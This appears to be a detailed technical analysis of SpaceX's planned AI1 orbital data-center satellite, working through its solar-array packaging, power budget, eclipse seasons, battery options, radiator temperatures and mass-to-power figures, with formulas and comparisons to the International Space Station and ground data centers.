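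Starship is 9 meters in diameter, and SpaceX's 2020 user guide listed a usable payload diameter of 8 meters. A blanket 8.6 meters deep wouldn't fit across that space in one piece. It could lie lengthwise in the rocket, or SpaceX could divide each wing into parallel strips. A 35-meter wing folded accordion-style into one-meter pleats would form a stack of 35 layers.

Rigid panels would take up far more room than blankets. Panels 25 millimeters thick with a total area of 600 square meters would occupy 15 cubic meters, not counting hinges and clearances. A padded blanket of the same area might need 3 millimeters per layer, or 1.8 cubic meters in all. In October, *Каждый спутник Star Mind от Маска получит панели мощностью свыше 250 кВт* (Jin, 2026) cited estimates of 30 to 50 satellites per Starship. Rigid arrays for that many would fill 450 to 750 cubic meters. A cylinder 8 meters wide and 10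 meters tall holds about 500 cubic meters, and the rest of each satellite would also need space.

Rigid panels would also be too heavy. The WorldView Legion panel weighs just under 25 kg, or 3.9 kg per square meter. A 600-square-meter array built that way would weigh up to 2.4 tons, more than the entire satellite should weigh based on SpaceX's figure of 70 kilowatts per ton. AI1 almost certainly has flexible arrays like those on Starlink, although this isn't in the June specifications.

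The array must then unfold by itself. A jammed boom could halve the satellite's power. Ground tests can't fully reproduce the unfolding, because a blanket that light can't support itself under gravity and engineers have to hang it from rails or cables. SpaceX's long experience with Starlink arrays is an advantage, but none of those arrays was nearly as large.

### Pointing, heat and vibration

Stiffness was one of the main requirements for the WorldView Legion array, because an imaging satellite has to turn quickly between targets and then hold still. AI1 has no camera and can turn slowly. Its laser links need accurate aim, but steerable mirrors can correct for small movements of the satellite's body. AI1 can therefore use wings that would be too flexible for an imaging satellite, as long as its pointing system doesn't make them swing.

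SpaceX says AI1 will use a sun-synchronous orbit but hasn't said whether it will be a dawn-dusk orbit. In a dawn-dusk orbit, the array needs to move only slightly to keep facing the Sun, because the Sun's direction changes by only about one degree a day.

Earth's gravity tends to turn a long satellite. It pulls slightly harder on the nearer wing than on the farther one, which produces a torque of up to

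$$\tau_{\max} = \tfrac{3}{2}\,n^2\,\Delta I$$

where n is the satellite's angular speed in orbit and ΔI the difference in its resistance to turning about its long and short axes. If the array weighs 900 kg and spreads evenly over 70 meters, the maximum at 600 km is about 0.65 newton-meters. That is roughly the torque of a 65-gram weight at the end of a one-meter arm, small but persistent. The satellite could avoid most of it by keeping one wingtip toward Earth, a stable position. In a dawn-dusk orbit it could do so without turning the array away from the Sun. But that position also limits where the radiator can point, so the designers can't choose it for the wings alone.

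Even in a dawn-dusk orbit, AI1 would cross Earth's shadow during part of the year, and the sudden temperature change can make the wings sway. When a thin blanket enters the shadow, it stops receiving sunlight but continues to radiate heat from both faces. A blanket that weighs 1 kg per square meter initially cools by about one degree per second. If one side of a boom cools faster than the other, the boom bends, which can move the wing. The Hubble Space Telescope's first solar arrays shook the telescope in this way as it passed between sunlight and shadow, and astronauts replaced them in 1993.

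### Drag at 600 km

Musk spoke of an altitude of "maybe" 600 to 800 km, while Tom's Hardware and TechSpot (2026) reported 600. The air at 600 km is extremely thin, about 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ kg per cubic meter at average solar activity, but a satellite there travels at 7.6 km per second. The drag force is

$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,v^2\,C_d\,A_f$$

where ρ is the air density, v the speed and A<sub>f</sub> the area that faces the direction of travel. C<sub>d</sub> depends on the satellite's shape and is typically about 2.2. If AI1's array flew broadside, the drag would be about 5.5 millinewtons, roughly the weight of half a gram on Earth.

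In a dawn-dusk orbit, the array presents much less area to the air. That area averages about 50 square meters over a revolution near the equinoxes and 200 near the less favorable solstice. For much of the year, the radiator may add more drag than the array. It works best edge-on to both the Sun and Earth, which in this orbit puts its flat side toward the direction of travel. With all 110 square meters facing forward, total drag would range from about 1.5 to 2.8 millinewtons.

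Thrusters can easily overcome this drag. Resisting 2 millinewtons for five years would take about 13 kg of propellant in an electric thruster with an exhaust speed of 25 km per second. The designers need a margin because an active Sun heats the upper atmosphere and can increase its density several times. Sunlight pushes on the array with a force of 2.7 millinewtons, which is similar to the drag, but it pushes mostly at right angles to the direction of travel, so it does little to slow the satellite.

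### Starlink technology and production in Bastrop

Dahl said AI1 would use larger versions of the solar arrays developed for Starlink V3. He also said AI1's radiators were about the size of the V3's arrays, which suggests that a V3 has roughly 110 square meters of array and that AI1 would have more than five times as much. SpaceX plans to make the arrays in Bastrop, Texas, at a complex called Gigasat. According to Quartz, the site covers more than 1,000 acres and could hold 11 million square feet of factory space. Musk said the solar factory was already under construction and that he expected a reasonable production volume by the end of 2027. By then, he hoped to be launching computing capacity at a rate of one gigawatt a year. At 120 to 150 kilowatts per satellite, that rate would require roughly 6,700 to 8,300 satellites and 4 to 5 square kilometers of solar array a year.

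## June 2026: how much of the power goes to compute

In June 2026, SpaceX's Starmind page listed AI1's compute payload at 150 kilowatts peak and 120 kilowatts average. Quartz gives the total rating of the solar panels as 150 kilowatts. The average compute load is therefore 80 percent of the array's output, which leaves 30 kilowatts for everything else. At peak, the computer would use as much power as the array generates.

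The match between the two 150-kilowatt figures looks odd, because no satellite can pass all of its array's output to the processors. *Elon Musk wants to put 1 million AI satellites in space* reports 150 and 120 kilowatts as the power each satellite would generate. SpaceX's page, however, lists both figures under the compute payload, and the June video compares both with the consumption of a rack of processors. This suggests that the computer can briefly draw 150 kilowatts. The numbers would also fit together if the array produced 150 kilowatts and the computer received 120, but that would not match how SpaceX presents them. SpaceX has published no breakdown of the remaining power.

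### One rack of processors

In the transcript *Elon Musk's Full SpaceX Update From Today*, Dahl says that the first satellite had to be "compelling" and that a peak of around 150 kilowatts seemed the right place to start. The 120-kilowatt figure came from experience with the workloads of xAI, which SpaceX had acquired. The transcript may combine Dahl's and Musk's remarks, since BGR's *SpaceX's First-Ever Orbital Data Center Is Coming With A Powerful Payload* credits Musk with calling these levels "a reasonable place to start". Neither man derived either figure from how much power the satellite's power system could spare.

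Musk compared the load with that of an Nvidia GB300 rack, a cabinet that holds 72 graphics processors (GPUs) along with central processors, memory and switches. He put the rack's peak at around 140 kilowatts, a figure Tom's Hardware also gives for a rack on the ground. That is about 1.9 kilowatts per GPU, including each one's share of the other equipment. Musk said it was almost impossible to get a rack to draw that much and that 120 kilowatts was a more reasonable average. AI1's peak rating is 10 kilowatts higher than the rack's.

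A rack's power use stays below its peak by an amount that depends on the work. When many GPUs train a model together, they calculate at the same time, then pause to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls together. When they process users' requests, their power use depends on the number and length of the requests. The 120-kilowatt figure is for a typical mix of work at xAI and could be too low for long, steady jobs.

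The comparison gives a sense of scale, but AI1 may carry different chips. In June the reference design allowed for either the GB300 or Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, and SpaceX planned another design for TPUs, Google's AI processors. A rack on the ground also has power supplies that convert alternating current to direct current, and usually some fans. Solar arrays produce direct current and fans are useless in a vacuum, so the same processors might draw a few percent less power in orbit. At 120 kilowatts per satellite, matching a data center with 100 megawatts of computing equipment would take about 830 satellites.

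### Where the other 30 kilowatts could go

The largest loss probably occurs before the electricity reaches any equipment. Turyshev assumes an efficiency of 88 to 95 percent between the array and the regulated supply, at which AI1 would lose 7.5 to 18 of its 150 kilowatts. The compute figure already includes losses in the computer's own power supplies.

The coolant pumps come next. Turyshev estimates their power from the pressure they must overcome and the amount of coolant they must move:

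$$P_{\text{pump}} = \frac{\Delta p}{\eta_p}\,\frac{\dot m}{\rho}, \qquad \dot m = \frac{Q}{c_p\,\Delta T}$$

Here Δp is the pressure drop around the loop, η<sub>p</sub> is the pump efficiency and ρ is the coolant's density. The mass flow ṁ depends on the heat Q, the coolant's heat capacity c<sub>p</sub> and its temperature rise ΔT as it passes the processors. To carry 150 kilowatts while warming by 10 degrees, a mixture of water and antifreeze must flow at about 4 liters per second. With a pressure drop of 2 bar and a pump efficiency of 50 percent, the pumps draw 1.6 kilowatts.

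That figure depends heavily on the temperature rise. Allowing only 5 degrees would double the required flow, and in the same pipes the pressure drop would roughly quadruple. The pumps would then need eight times the power, or 13 kilowatts. Designers can avoid this with wider pipes, but those hold more coolant and weigh more.

Musk expected AI1 to have laser links with a capacity of about a terabit per second. Turyshev cites demonstrations of laser links from orbit at 100 to 200 gigabits per second, so a terabit per second might take five to ten such terminals. At an assumed 100 watts each, they would draw 0.5 to 1 kilowatt.

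Thrusters need very little power on average. To offset the 2 millinewtons of drag calculated earlier, an electric thruster with an exhaust speed of 25 km per second and an efficiency of 50 percent would use 50 watts. In practice, a larger thruster would fire for short periods. SpaceX says the argon thruster on its V2 Mini satellites produces 170 millinewtons of thrust and uses 4.2 kilowatts. That thruster could offset the drag by firing for 17 minutes a day, and the computer could slow down slightly during those minutes.

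The table adds an allowance for pointing, flight computers, radios and heaters.

| Use | Estimated power | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion losses | 7.5–18 kW | Turyshev's efficiency range |
| Coolant pumps | 1.6 kW | Turyshev's formula, assumed coolant loop |
| Laser links | 0.5–1 kW | Five to ten terminals, assumed 100 W each |
| Thrusters | 0.05 kW on average | Drag at 600 km |
| Pointing, flight computers, radios, heaters | 1–2 kW | Assumed |
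| Total | 11–23 kW | |

The estimates leave 7 to 19 of the 30 kilowatts for battery charging and array aging. The calculations below use a conversion loss of 8 percent, or 12 kilowatts, and a steady 5 kilowatts for the other equipment. A new array could then supply the computer with up to 133 kilowatts in sunlight.

*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* uses a ratio of 1.25 between total power and compute power, the same as the ratio between AI1's published figures of 150 and 120 kilowatts. But the paper measures total power at the regulated supply, after the losses from the array. By that method, a 120-kilowatt computer needs 150 kilowatts at the supply and about 158 to 170 at the array. AI1's figures therefore leave somewhat less power for losses and for systems other than the computer.

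### Peaks above the array's output

When the computer draws 150 kilowatts, the satellite needs 155 kilowatts at its regulated supply, but the array delivers only 138. A battery must provide the other 17 kilowatts. A ten-minute peak would use just under 3 kilowatt-hours of stored energy, and an hour at peak would use 17.

Recharging limits how often the computer can run at peak. When the computer drops back to 120 kilowatts, the array has 13 kilowatts left to recharge the battery. If the battery delivers 90 percent of the energy put into it, each minute at peak takes about a minute and a half to recharge. An aging array has less spare power, so peaks must become shorter or less frequent.

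Surges of a second or less are easier to handle because capacitors in the rack's power supplies can smooth them. A battery must also tolerate the current of a large surge, and a small one could hold enough energy for a short peak but be unable to release it fast enough. SpaceX didn't mention a battery in the June specifications, but its later description of battery-assisted peaks of 250 kilowatts shows that the revised design has one.

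### How aging reduces the margin

If 150 kilowatts is the output of a new array, the power available for computing falls every year. The table subtracts the same 8 percent for conversion and 5 kilowatts for other equipment. The range of remaining output is close to Turyshev's 75 to 95 percent at the end of an array's life.

| Share of original output | Array output | Available for computing in sunlight |
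|---|---|---|
| 100% | 150 kW | 133 kW |
| 95% | 143 kW | 126 kW |
| 90% | 135 kW | 119 kW |
| 80% | 120 kW | 105 kW |
| 75% | 113 kW | 99 kW |

AI1 could lose a little over 9 percent of its array's output and still run the computer at 120 kilowatts in sunlight. The space station offers a rough guide to how soon the loss might exceed that. Its original solar wings had lost a third of their output by 2021, after an average of 15 years in orbit, which is equivalent to a constant rate of 2.7 percent a year. At that rate, AI1's array would lose about 13 percent in five years. It would then generate 131 kilowatts, leaving about 115 for the computer.

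The station flies lower, enters Earth's shadow on every orbit and uses older silicon cells, so AI1's array may age faster or slower than the station's. Still, the two published figures are consistent if 150 kilowatts is the output of a new array and 120 kilowatts is the computing power SpaceX hopes to maintain for most of a five-year life.

Earth's changing distance from the Sun also affects the output. An array that averages 150 kilowatts over the year would generate 155 in early January and 145 in early July. This 10-kilowatt difference is as large as several of the loads in the power budget, though operators can plan for it.

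### Three months of eclipses

The calculations so far assume the satellite is in sunlight. At 600 km, even a dawn-dusk orbit has continuous sunlight for only about nine months of the year, although SpaceX states that AI1 satellites in sun-synchronous orbit "capture continuous solar power".

Near one solstice, the angle between the Sun and the orbital plane falls to 58.8 degrees at this altitude. Avoiding Earth's shadow would take at least 66.1 degrees. The share of each orbit it spends in shadow is

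$$f = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{\sqrt{1-(R/r)^2}}{\cos\beta}\right)$$

where R is Earth's radius, r the radius of the orbit and β the angle between the Sun and the orbital plane. For AI1 the square root is 0.406 and the cosine of 58.8 degrees is 0.518, which gives a share of 21.4 percent. One orbit takes 96.7 minutes, so the longest eclipse lasts 20.7 minutes.

The same angles determine the length of the eclipse season. In the unfavorable half of the year, eclipses occur when the Sun is more than 16.1 degrees from the equator (90 degrees minus the orbit's 7.8-degree tilt from the poles and the 66.1 degrees required to avoid eclipses). The season lasts from early November to early February for a satellite that crosses the equator northward at 6 a.m., and from early May to early August for one that crosses northward at 6 p.m.

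*Eclipse-minimising sun-synchronous orbits in a mean-Sun rotating frame* (Cooper and Nikas, 2026) reaches the same result with a day-by-day model of the Sun's position. At 600 km, the model gives 92 days a year with eclipses, a total of 379 hours in shadow, and sunlight for 95.7 percent of the year. The paper also compares the model with three solar observatories in dawn-dusk orbits. One of them, NASA's IRIS, flies at 620 to 670 km and has no eclipses from the start of February to the end of October. The model predicts an eclipse season for IRIS from 7 November to 3 February.

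The formula treats Earth's shadow as a cylinder. In a more detailed simulation of other dawn-dusk orbits that used a cone-shaped shadow and included the pull of the Sun and Moon, the longest eclipses were less than a minute shorter.

These figures assume a dawn-dusk orbit, which SpaceX hasn't confirmed. Cooper and Nikas consider it the only choice consistent with the company's stated purpose. A satellite at 600 km can be about half an hour off that orbit and still spend less than 5 percent of the year in shadow. In a noon-midnight orbit, it would spend about 35 minutes of every orbit in shadow.

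SpaceX was more precise in its application than on its web page, claiming that satellites in high sun-synchronous orbits can be in sunlight more than 99 percent of the time. Cooper and Nikas calculate that a satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit reaches 99 percent at about 1,110 km, far above the altitudes SpaceX has mentioned for AI1.

### A battery or slower processors

Running the computer at 120 kilowatts through a 21-minute eclipse takes 42 kilowatt-hours. At the 80 usable watt-hours per kilogram derived earlier, the battery cells would weigh 525 kg, about a quarter of a satellite that should weigh around two tons. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* assumes 75 to 150 usable watt-hours per kilogram for a complete storage system at the end of its life. At those values, the complete system would weigh 280 to 560 kg.

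AI1 might be toward the lighter end because its battery would be used less often than most. The satellite would go through about 1,370 eclipses a year, compared with more than 5,400 for one that enters the shadow on every orbit. With fewer cycles, the operators could drain the battery more deeply each time.

But a bigger battery can't solve the problem alone, because the array is too small to recharge it. When eclipses are longest, the satellite is in sunlight for only 76 minutes of each 96.7-minute orbit, so a 150-kilowatt array averages 118 kilowatts. That is less than the 120 kilowatts the computer alone would need, even with no losses. The stronger sunlight of December would raise the average to about 122 kilowatts, which still leaves far too little for losses and other equipment.

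The table compares four ways to operate AI1 during the longest eclipses. It uses the conversion loss, equipment load and battery efficiency from the earlier examples, and assumes that idle processors draw 30 kilowatts.

| Operation | Array | Compute in sunlight | Compute in shadow | Average compute | Battery cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same load throughout | 150 kW | 101 kW | 101 kW | 101 kW | 460 kg |
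| Processors idle in shadow | 150 kW | 122 kW | 30 kW | 103 kW | 150 kg |
| Processors off in shadow | 150 kW | 131 kW | 0 | 103 kW | 20 kg |
| 120 kW throughout | 177 kW | 120 kW | 120 kW | 120 kW | 540 kg |

With the 150-kilowatt array, the large battery adds no computing. The satellite has a limited amount of energy per orbit, and a tenth of the energy put into the battery is lost, so using the electricity as it arrives gives slightly more computing. The idle row's average includes the power the processors draw while doing no useful work, so turning them off is better than the table suggests. To keep the computer at 120 kilowatts throughout, SpaceX would need both the battery and an array 18 percent larger.

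The battery would provide uninterrupted service, which matters for some customers. Someone using a chatbot can't wait 20 minutes for an answer, though Starlink could pass the request to another satellite in sunlight. A long training run is harder to move. It can save its progress and resume after the eclipse, but if it spans many satellites, one that stops computing in shadow may delay the others. At most about a fifth of the satellites spread around an orbit would be in shadow at once, but different satellites would enter shadow throughout the day.

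Operators know the time of every eclipse well in advance. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) proposes using orbit predictions, planned turns of the satellite and scheduled communications to set a power limit that changes over time. The software that assigns AI jobs can check this limit, and should reduce or refuse work before the battery's charge or the supply voltage becomes critical. For AI1, this could mean saving a job's progress a minute before sunset and restarting the processors as the solar array's output recovers.

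Cooper and Nikas point out that solder joints and mechanisms age as they repeatedly cool and warm up, so frequent pauses add wear. Keeping the processors idling would reduce the temperature changes, and a battery of about 150 kg is much easier to accommodate than one of 460 kg. A small battery with slower processors therefore seems the most sensible choice for a satellite with AI1's June specifications.

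Eclipses reduce the computer's average power less over a full year than on the worst days. If the computer runs at 120 kilowatts whenever the satellite is in sunlight and turns off in shadow, it averages 115 kilowatts over the year. With a new array, it could run at up to 133 kilowatts in sunlight, raising the yearly average to about 127 kilowatts. A new satellite could therefore average 120 kilowatts over a year, but not over every orbit. SpaceX hasn't said over what period it calculates its average.

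### Compared with a data center on the ground

Data center operators on the ground measure overhead by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total electricity a facility uses divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. Uptime Institute surveys have put the industry average at around 1.55 in recent years, while Google reports about 1.1 for its own data centers.

Under the assumptions used here, a new AI1 satellite running its computer at 120 kilowatts in sunlight would need about 136 kilowatts from its 150-kilowatt array. Its PUE would be 1.13, far better than the average data center and close to the best. The other 14 kilowatts are spare capacity, which shrinks as the array ages. Dividing the array's full capacity by the average compute load gives a higher ratio, 1.25, because it includes power the satellite doesn't use.

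The pump estimate allows a rough check of SpaceX's claim that its satellites cut cooling power by a factor of ten. In an average data center, 120 kilowatts of computing comes with 66 kilowatts of overhead. If two-thirds of that goes to cooling, AI1's 1.6 kilowatts of pumping would be less than a twentieth of the data center's cooling power. In one of the most efficient data centers, the overhead is about 12 kilowatts. If half of that goes to cooling, AI1 would use roughly a quarter as much power for cooling. SpaceX's factor of ten is reasonable compared with an average data center but too generous compared with the most efficient ones. It also depends on the coolant loop not needing much more pumping than assumed here.

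Eliminating cooling power entirely would save the best data centers only about 5 percent of their electricity. The cost of the cooling equipment could matter more. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* estimates that thermal hardware would account for 2 to 5 percent of an orbital data center's total cost, less than data centers on the ground spend on cooling. That estimate assumes lightweight radiators that no one has yet flown at the necessary size.

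## June 2026: the radiator that must shed the heat

AI1's radiator limits its computing power just as its solar array does. If the equipment produces more heat than the radiator sheds, the excess warms the coolant and then the chips. The coolant can absorb this excess only briefly, since 27 kilowatts would warm 100 kg of water-based coolant by about 4 degrees a minute. Over any longer period, the satellite can use only as much electricity as it can shed as heat.

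With the losses estimated earlier, the satellite produces about 136 kilowatts of heat when the computer draws its average of 120, and 167 when it draws its peak of 150. The calculations below assume that all of this heat leaves through the radiator. SpaceX increased the satellite's power later in the summer, which raises both figures.

### Liquid loops and shielding

AI1's radiator has an area of 110 square meters and redundant pumping loops, according to Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026). In such a loop, coolant flows through metal plates mounted on the chips and then through tubes in the radiator panels. Tom's Hardware also lists shielding against micrometeoroids, fast grains of rock that could puncture a coolant tube.

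SpaceX hasn't named the coolant, but TechSpot considers ammonia more plausible than water. Ammonia doesn't freeze until −77°C, but it needs a pressure of about 33 bar to stay liquid at 70°C. The International Space Station's ammonia loops normally run at about 21 bar and have a design limit of 34 bar. A mixture of water and antifreeze needs far less pressure, but the one Nvidia uses freezes at around −10°C, and a lightweight radiator could get that cold during a 21-minute eclipse if the computer were off.

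The station also shows how well armored tubes survive. Each of its radiator panels contains 22 thin tubes of a strong nickel alloy inside protective aluminum channels (Rodriguez and Morton, 2026, *ISS Radiator Face Sheet Anomaly Investigation and Return to Function*). Micrometeoroids or debris have hit every radiator, but no strike has yet caused a leak.

Photographs in 2008 showed the most serious damage, a panel whose aluminum skin had peeled away. Investigators concluded that a tiny flaw in a tube inside the panel had most likely let gas build up under the skin until it burst. NASA emptied that radiator and didn't return it to service until January 2025. Only x-rays or helium leak tests of the raw tubing could have revealed the flaw, and NASA hadn't required either. SpaceX would need to catch such flaws in thousands of radiators a year.

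The value of a second coolant loop depends on the layout. If each loop serves half the radiator, losing one would leave enough cooling for only about 60 kilowatts of computing. If the tubes of both loops run side by side through every panel, the remaining loop can still use most of the surface.

### How hot the radiator must run

The heat a surface radiates depends on its area and, much more strongly, on its temperature:

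$$Q = \varepsilon\,\sigma A\,T^4$$

Here Q is the heat in watts, A the emitting area in square meters and T the absolute temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273). The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, and ε is the emissivity, which is 1 for a perfect emitter. Most radiators have coatings with an emissivity above 0.8 that absorb less than 20 percent of sunlight, according to the *Spacecraft Thermal Control Handbook, Volume I*. White paint is a common choice.

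Musk gave a design figure of about 1,400 watts per square meter. For 110 square meters this comes to 154 kilowatts. Because the panel radiates from both faces, the emitting area is 220 square meters and each face has to shed 700 watts per square meter. At an emissivity of 0.9, the required temperature is

$$T = \left(\frac{154{,}000}{0.9 \times 5.67\times10^{-8} \times 220}\right)^{1/4} \approx 342\ \text{K} = 69\,°\text{C}$$

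Musk's figure of 1,400 watts almost certainly combines both faces of the radiator. If each face had to shed that much, the radiator would have to run at 134°C, which is far too hot for coolant returning to silicon processors.

The design Musk showed in March had a radiator of about 100 square meters to shed roughly 100 kilowatts, which requires a radiator temperature of only 41°C by the same formula. AI1 has 50 percent more power but only 10 percent more radiator area, so its radiator has to run much hotter.

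### Heat from Earth and the solar wings

These temperatures don't account for the heat that the radiator absorbs from its surroundings. A white coating reflects most sunlight but not most infrared, because, as the blogger Sean Goedecke points out, a good emitter is also a good absorber. Earth gives off about 240 watts of infrared per square meter. At an altitude of 600 km, a radiator edge-on to Earth receives about a quarter of that on each face and absorbs 90 percent of it. Over 220 square meters, this comes to 12 kilowatts. Sunlight reflected from Earth adds as much as 2 kilowatts more.

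At 69°C, the radiator can therefore remove only about 140 kilowatts from the equipment, although it emits 154. Its margin over the average heat load of 136 kilowatts shrinks from 18 to 4 kilowatts. At peak load, the shortfall grows from 13 to 27 kilowatts, and the radiator has to get hotter to make up the difference.

The satellite's own wings may heat the radiator more than Earth does. They run at about 50°C and radiate from both sides. If the radiator stood directly behind the array like a fin, with a wing on either side and no gap between them, it would absorb roughly another 20 kilowatts. It would absorb much less if it hung below the wings, like the stem of a T. The last column of the table is therefore a pessimistic case.

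| Heat from the equipment | No absorbed heat | Earth only (14 kW) | Earth and wings (34 kW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 136 kW, average load | 59°C | 67°C | 78°C |
| 154 kW, Musk's figure | 69°C | 77°C | 87°C |
| 167 kW, peak load | 76°C | 83°C | 93°C |

These are average surface temperatures, and the coolant must be a few degrees hotter for heat to flow from it into the panels. Pointing errors also add a little heat. If the radiator turned 5 degrees away from edge-on to the Sun, a coating that absorbs 20 percent of sunlight would take in another 2.6 kilowatts.

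### Cooler coolant for AI racks

Current AI hardware needs cooler liquid than this. According to NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, Rubin servers can take in coolant at up to 45°C and release it at about 55°C. Coolant that cools by 10 degrees in a radiator averaging 67°C would return to the servers at 62°C, which is 17 degrees too hot.

Rubin is a relevant guide because SpaceX named it in June as one option for AI1. GeekRadar's *NVIDIA’s Kyber Galaxy fits 72 GPUs into a smaller box* (2026) reports that the enclosure Nvidia and SpaceX announced in December also holds 72 Rubin processors. Nvidia may allow warmer coolant in orbit than on the ground.

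If it doesn't, AI1's radiator would average about 50°C and emit 122 kilowatts, of which 14 would only balance the heat absorbed from Earth. The remaining 108 kilowatts would be enough to remove the heat from about 95 kilowatts of computing plus the satellite's other loads, well below the advertised average of 120.

SpaceX could make up the difference with a larger radiator. One of about 138 square meters, a quarter larger, could handle the average load at 50°C, and one of 169 square meters could handle the peak continuously. Slowing the coolant so that it warmed by 20 degrees instead of 10 as it passed the chips would also help a little. The radiator's average temperature would rise to 55°C and it could shed another 8 kilowatts, but some chips would run hotter.

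AI1 is unlikely to use a heat pump, which would work like a refrigerator to keep the chips cool while the radiator ran at about 80°C. At half the maximum efficiency that physics allows, the pump would use about 25 kilowatts, but a new AI1 array has only about 14 kilowatts to spare at the average load. SpaceX also says its satellites won't need chillers.

The remaining option is processors that tolerate hotter coolant. At the March event, Musk described a chip called D3, designed to run hotter than chips on the ground, according to SpaceNews. It would come from Terafab, which SpaceX had not yet built, so it can't solve the problem for the first satellites. A radiator of the published area can't shed enough heat at 120 kilowatts with the current coolant limit, so the area or the limit has to change, or the computer has to run at lower power.

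### The space station comparison

Skeptics often point to the International Space Station, whose main cooling system sheds about 70 kilowatts, half the heat of one modern AI rack. The station's radiators have an area of 422 square meters, according to Tom's Hardware, which cites the research firm SemiAnalysis. They therefore shed about 166 watts per square meter, and at that rate AI1 would need 820 square meters of radiator for its average load.

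The radiator area is less certain than the comparison suggests. *To Boldly Go* (Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, 2026), SemiAnalysis's own study, gives 325 square meters. NASA's *Active Thermal Control System (ATCS) Overview* (2021) lists six radiators, each 23.3 by 3.4 meters, which comes to 475 square meters. The 422 figure may leave out the gaps between panels. Lockheed Martin (2000), which built the radiators, put the total at about 604 square meters, including smaller radiators that cool the power equipment. NASA's dimensions for those smaller radiators come to 170 square meters, which leaves 434 for the main system.

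All these figures include only one side of each panel, as does AI1's 110 square meters. Depending on which figure is used for the station, AI1's 1,400 watts per square meter is 6.5 to 9.5 times as high, so the way the area is counted can't explain most of the gap.

Temperature explains more. The station has to keep its crew comfortable, and one of its water loops runs at 4°C to serve equipment such as the cabin air conditioning. Ammonia reaches the station's heat exchangers at 2.8°C and, at full load, returns about 7 degrees warmer. Part of it then flows through the radiators, where NASA aims for an outlet temperature of −40°C. Valves mix this cold ammonia with warmer ammonia that has bypassed the radiators. A reasonable estimate of the average panel temperature is about −15°C.

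The table compares one square meter of panel on each craft. It assumes an emissivity of 0.9 and counts only heat absorbed from Earth.

| Per square meter of panel | Space station | AI1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average temperature | −15°C | 69°C |
| Emitted from both faces | 450 W | 1,400 W |
| Absorbed | 140 W | 130 W |
| Left for heat from equipment | 310 W | 1,270 W |
| Published figure | 166 W | 1,400 W |

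A cold radiator emits less and loses a larger share of its capacity to absorbed heat. Together, these effects account for a factor of about four. If the station's panels averaged 5°C instead, the factor would be 2.7.

The station's published figure is also only about half of what its panels could shed in ideal conditions. *Space Station Heat Rejection Subsystem Radiator Assembly Design and Development* (1995) shows that seventy kilowatts was a requirement the designers had to meet, so the figure isn't a physical limit. The station also holds some capacity in reserve. Rodriguez and Morton report that only nine of the twelve coolant paths contain ammonia. Operators usually park the radiators at fixed angles to reduce wear on the rotating joints, even though tracking the Sun would shed more heat. Warm structures nearby and uneven temperatures across each panel, which the table ignores, also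 reduce the heat shed.

AI1 will face some of these problems too, so the comparison shows how much SpaceX's figure depends on a hot, evenly heated panel with little reserve, though it doesn't prove that AI1's radiator is too small. Nishball and colleagues acknowledge that the station's system uses 30-year-old technology, with costs inflated to between $340 million and $500 million, but they still call cooling the largest structural constraint on computing in orbit.

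### Musk's answer to the critics

Musk called the debate about radiators "bizarre" at the March event and said that SpaceX, with 10,000 satellites in orbit, knew how to reject heat in space. Wang (2026) makes the same case in *SpaceX Has the Best Radiative Cooling Solution and It is Working*. Most of those satellites are V2 Minis, and Wang writes that each one has 10 to 15 kilowatts of electrical power and has to radiate the resulting heat.

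The fleet does show that SpaceX can keep electronics cool through years of sunlight and shadow. But its 10,000 small cooling systems aren't evidence that one large one would work, because each satellite sheds only its own heat. AI1 would have to shed roughly 9 to 14 times as much heat as a V2 Mini, even if all the V2 Mini's power turned into heat. A reader commenting on the Tom's Hardware article put Starlink satellites at only 1 to 3 kilowatts, which would make the difference far larger, but gave no source.

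At 50°C, a panel that radiates from both sides needs about 10 square meters to shed 10 kilowatts, and a flat satellite's own body can provide much of that area. AI1 needs more than ten times as much, so it has to pump liquid from a dense rack of processors to a large unfolding radiator and back, through joints that must not leak.

Musk's better argument was that the radiator is much smaller than the solar arrays. AI1 has 110 square meters of radiator, less than a fifth of its 600 square meters of array, because each square meter of radiator sheds several times as much power as a square meter of array generates. Even the 138 square meters needed at today's coolant temperatures would be less than a quarter of the array area. Forethought also considers cooling an easier problem than people commonly assume. A somewhat larger radiator would add mass and take up more room in the rocket, but on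 these figures it wouldn't make the satellite impossible.

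## June and July 2026: what 70 kilowatts per ton means

SpaceX lists AI1's "vehicle efficiency" as 70 kilowatts per ton. This figure determines how much computing fits on a rocket and how much of the satellite's cost comes from launching it. But SpaceX doesn't say what the satellite weighs, which power it counted or which kind of ton it used. Musk and Dahl didn't give a mass in the June video either.

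### Which power and which ton

If the figure refers to the peak compute load, the satellite's mass is

$$M = \frac{150\ \text{kW}}{70\ \text{kW/t}} = 2.14\ \text{t}$$

The solar array also generates 150 kilowatts, so counting generated power gives the same result. Using the average load of 120 kilowatts lowers the mass to 1.71 tons. An American company could mean the US short ton of 907 kg, which would lower both results by 9 percent.

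The table shows these four cases and, for comparison, the 3,000-kg satellite in SpaceX's May letter to the FCC. The last two columns assume a Starship that carries 100 metric tons.

| Basis | Mass | Peak compute | Average compute | Satellites per 100 t | Average compute per 100 t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak power, metric tons | 2.14 t | 70 W/kg | 56 W/kg | 46 | 5.5 MW |
| Average power, metric tons | 1.71 t | 88 W/kg | 70 W/kg | 58 | 7.0 MW |
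| Peak power, short tons | 1.94 t | 77 W/kg | 62 W/kg | 51 | 6.1 MW |
| Average power, short tons | 1.56 t | 96 W/kg | 77 W/kg | 64 | 7.7 MW |
| Mass in the May letter | 3.00 t | 50 W/kg | 40 W/kg | 33 | 4.0 MW |

A mass of 2.14 tons is the most likely of the four. SpaceX used metric tons for its January target, and its web page gives AI1's dimensions in meters first. A company advertising a high ratio also has reason to use the larger of its two power figures. At that mass, each kilogram launched carries 70 watts of peak compute but only 56 watts of average compute, and the average determines how much work the satellite does.

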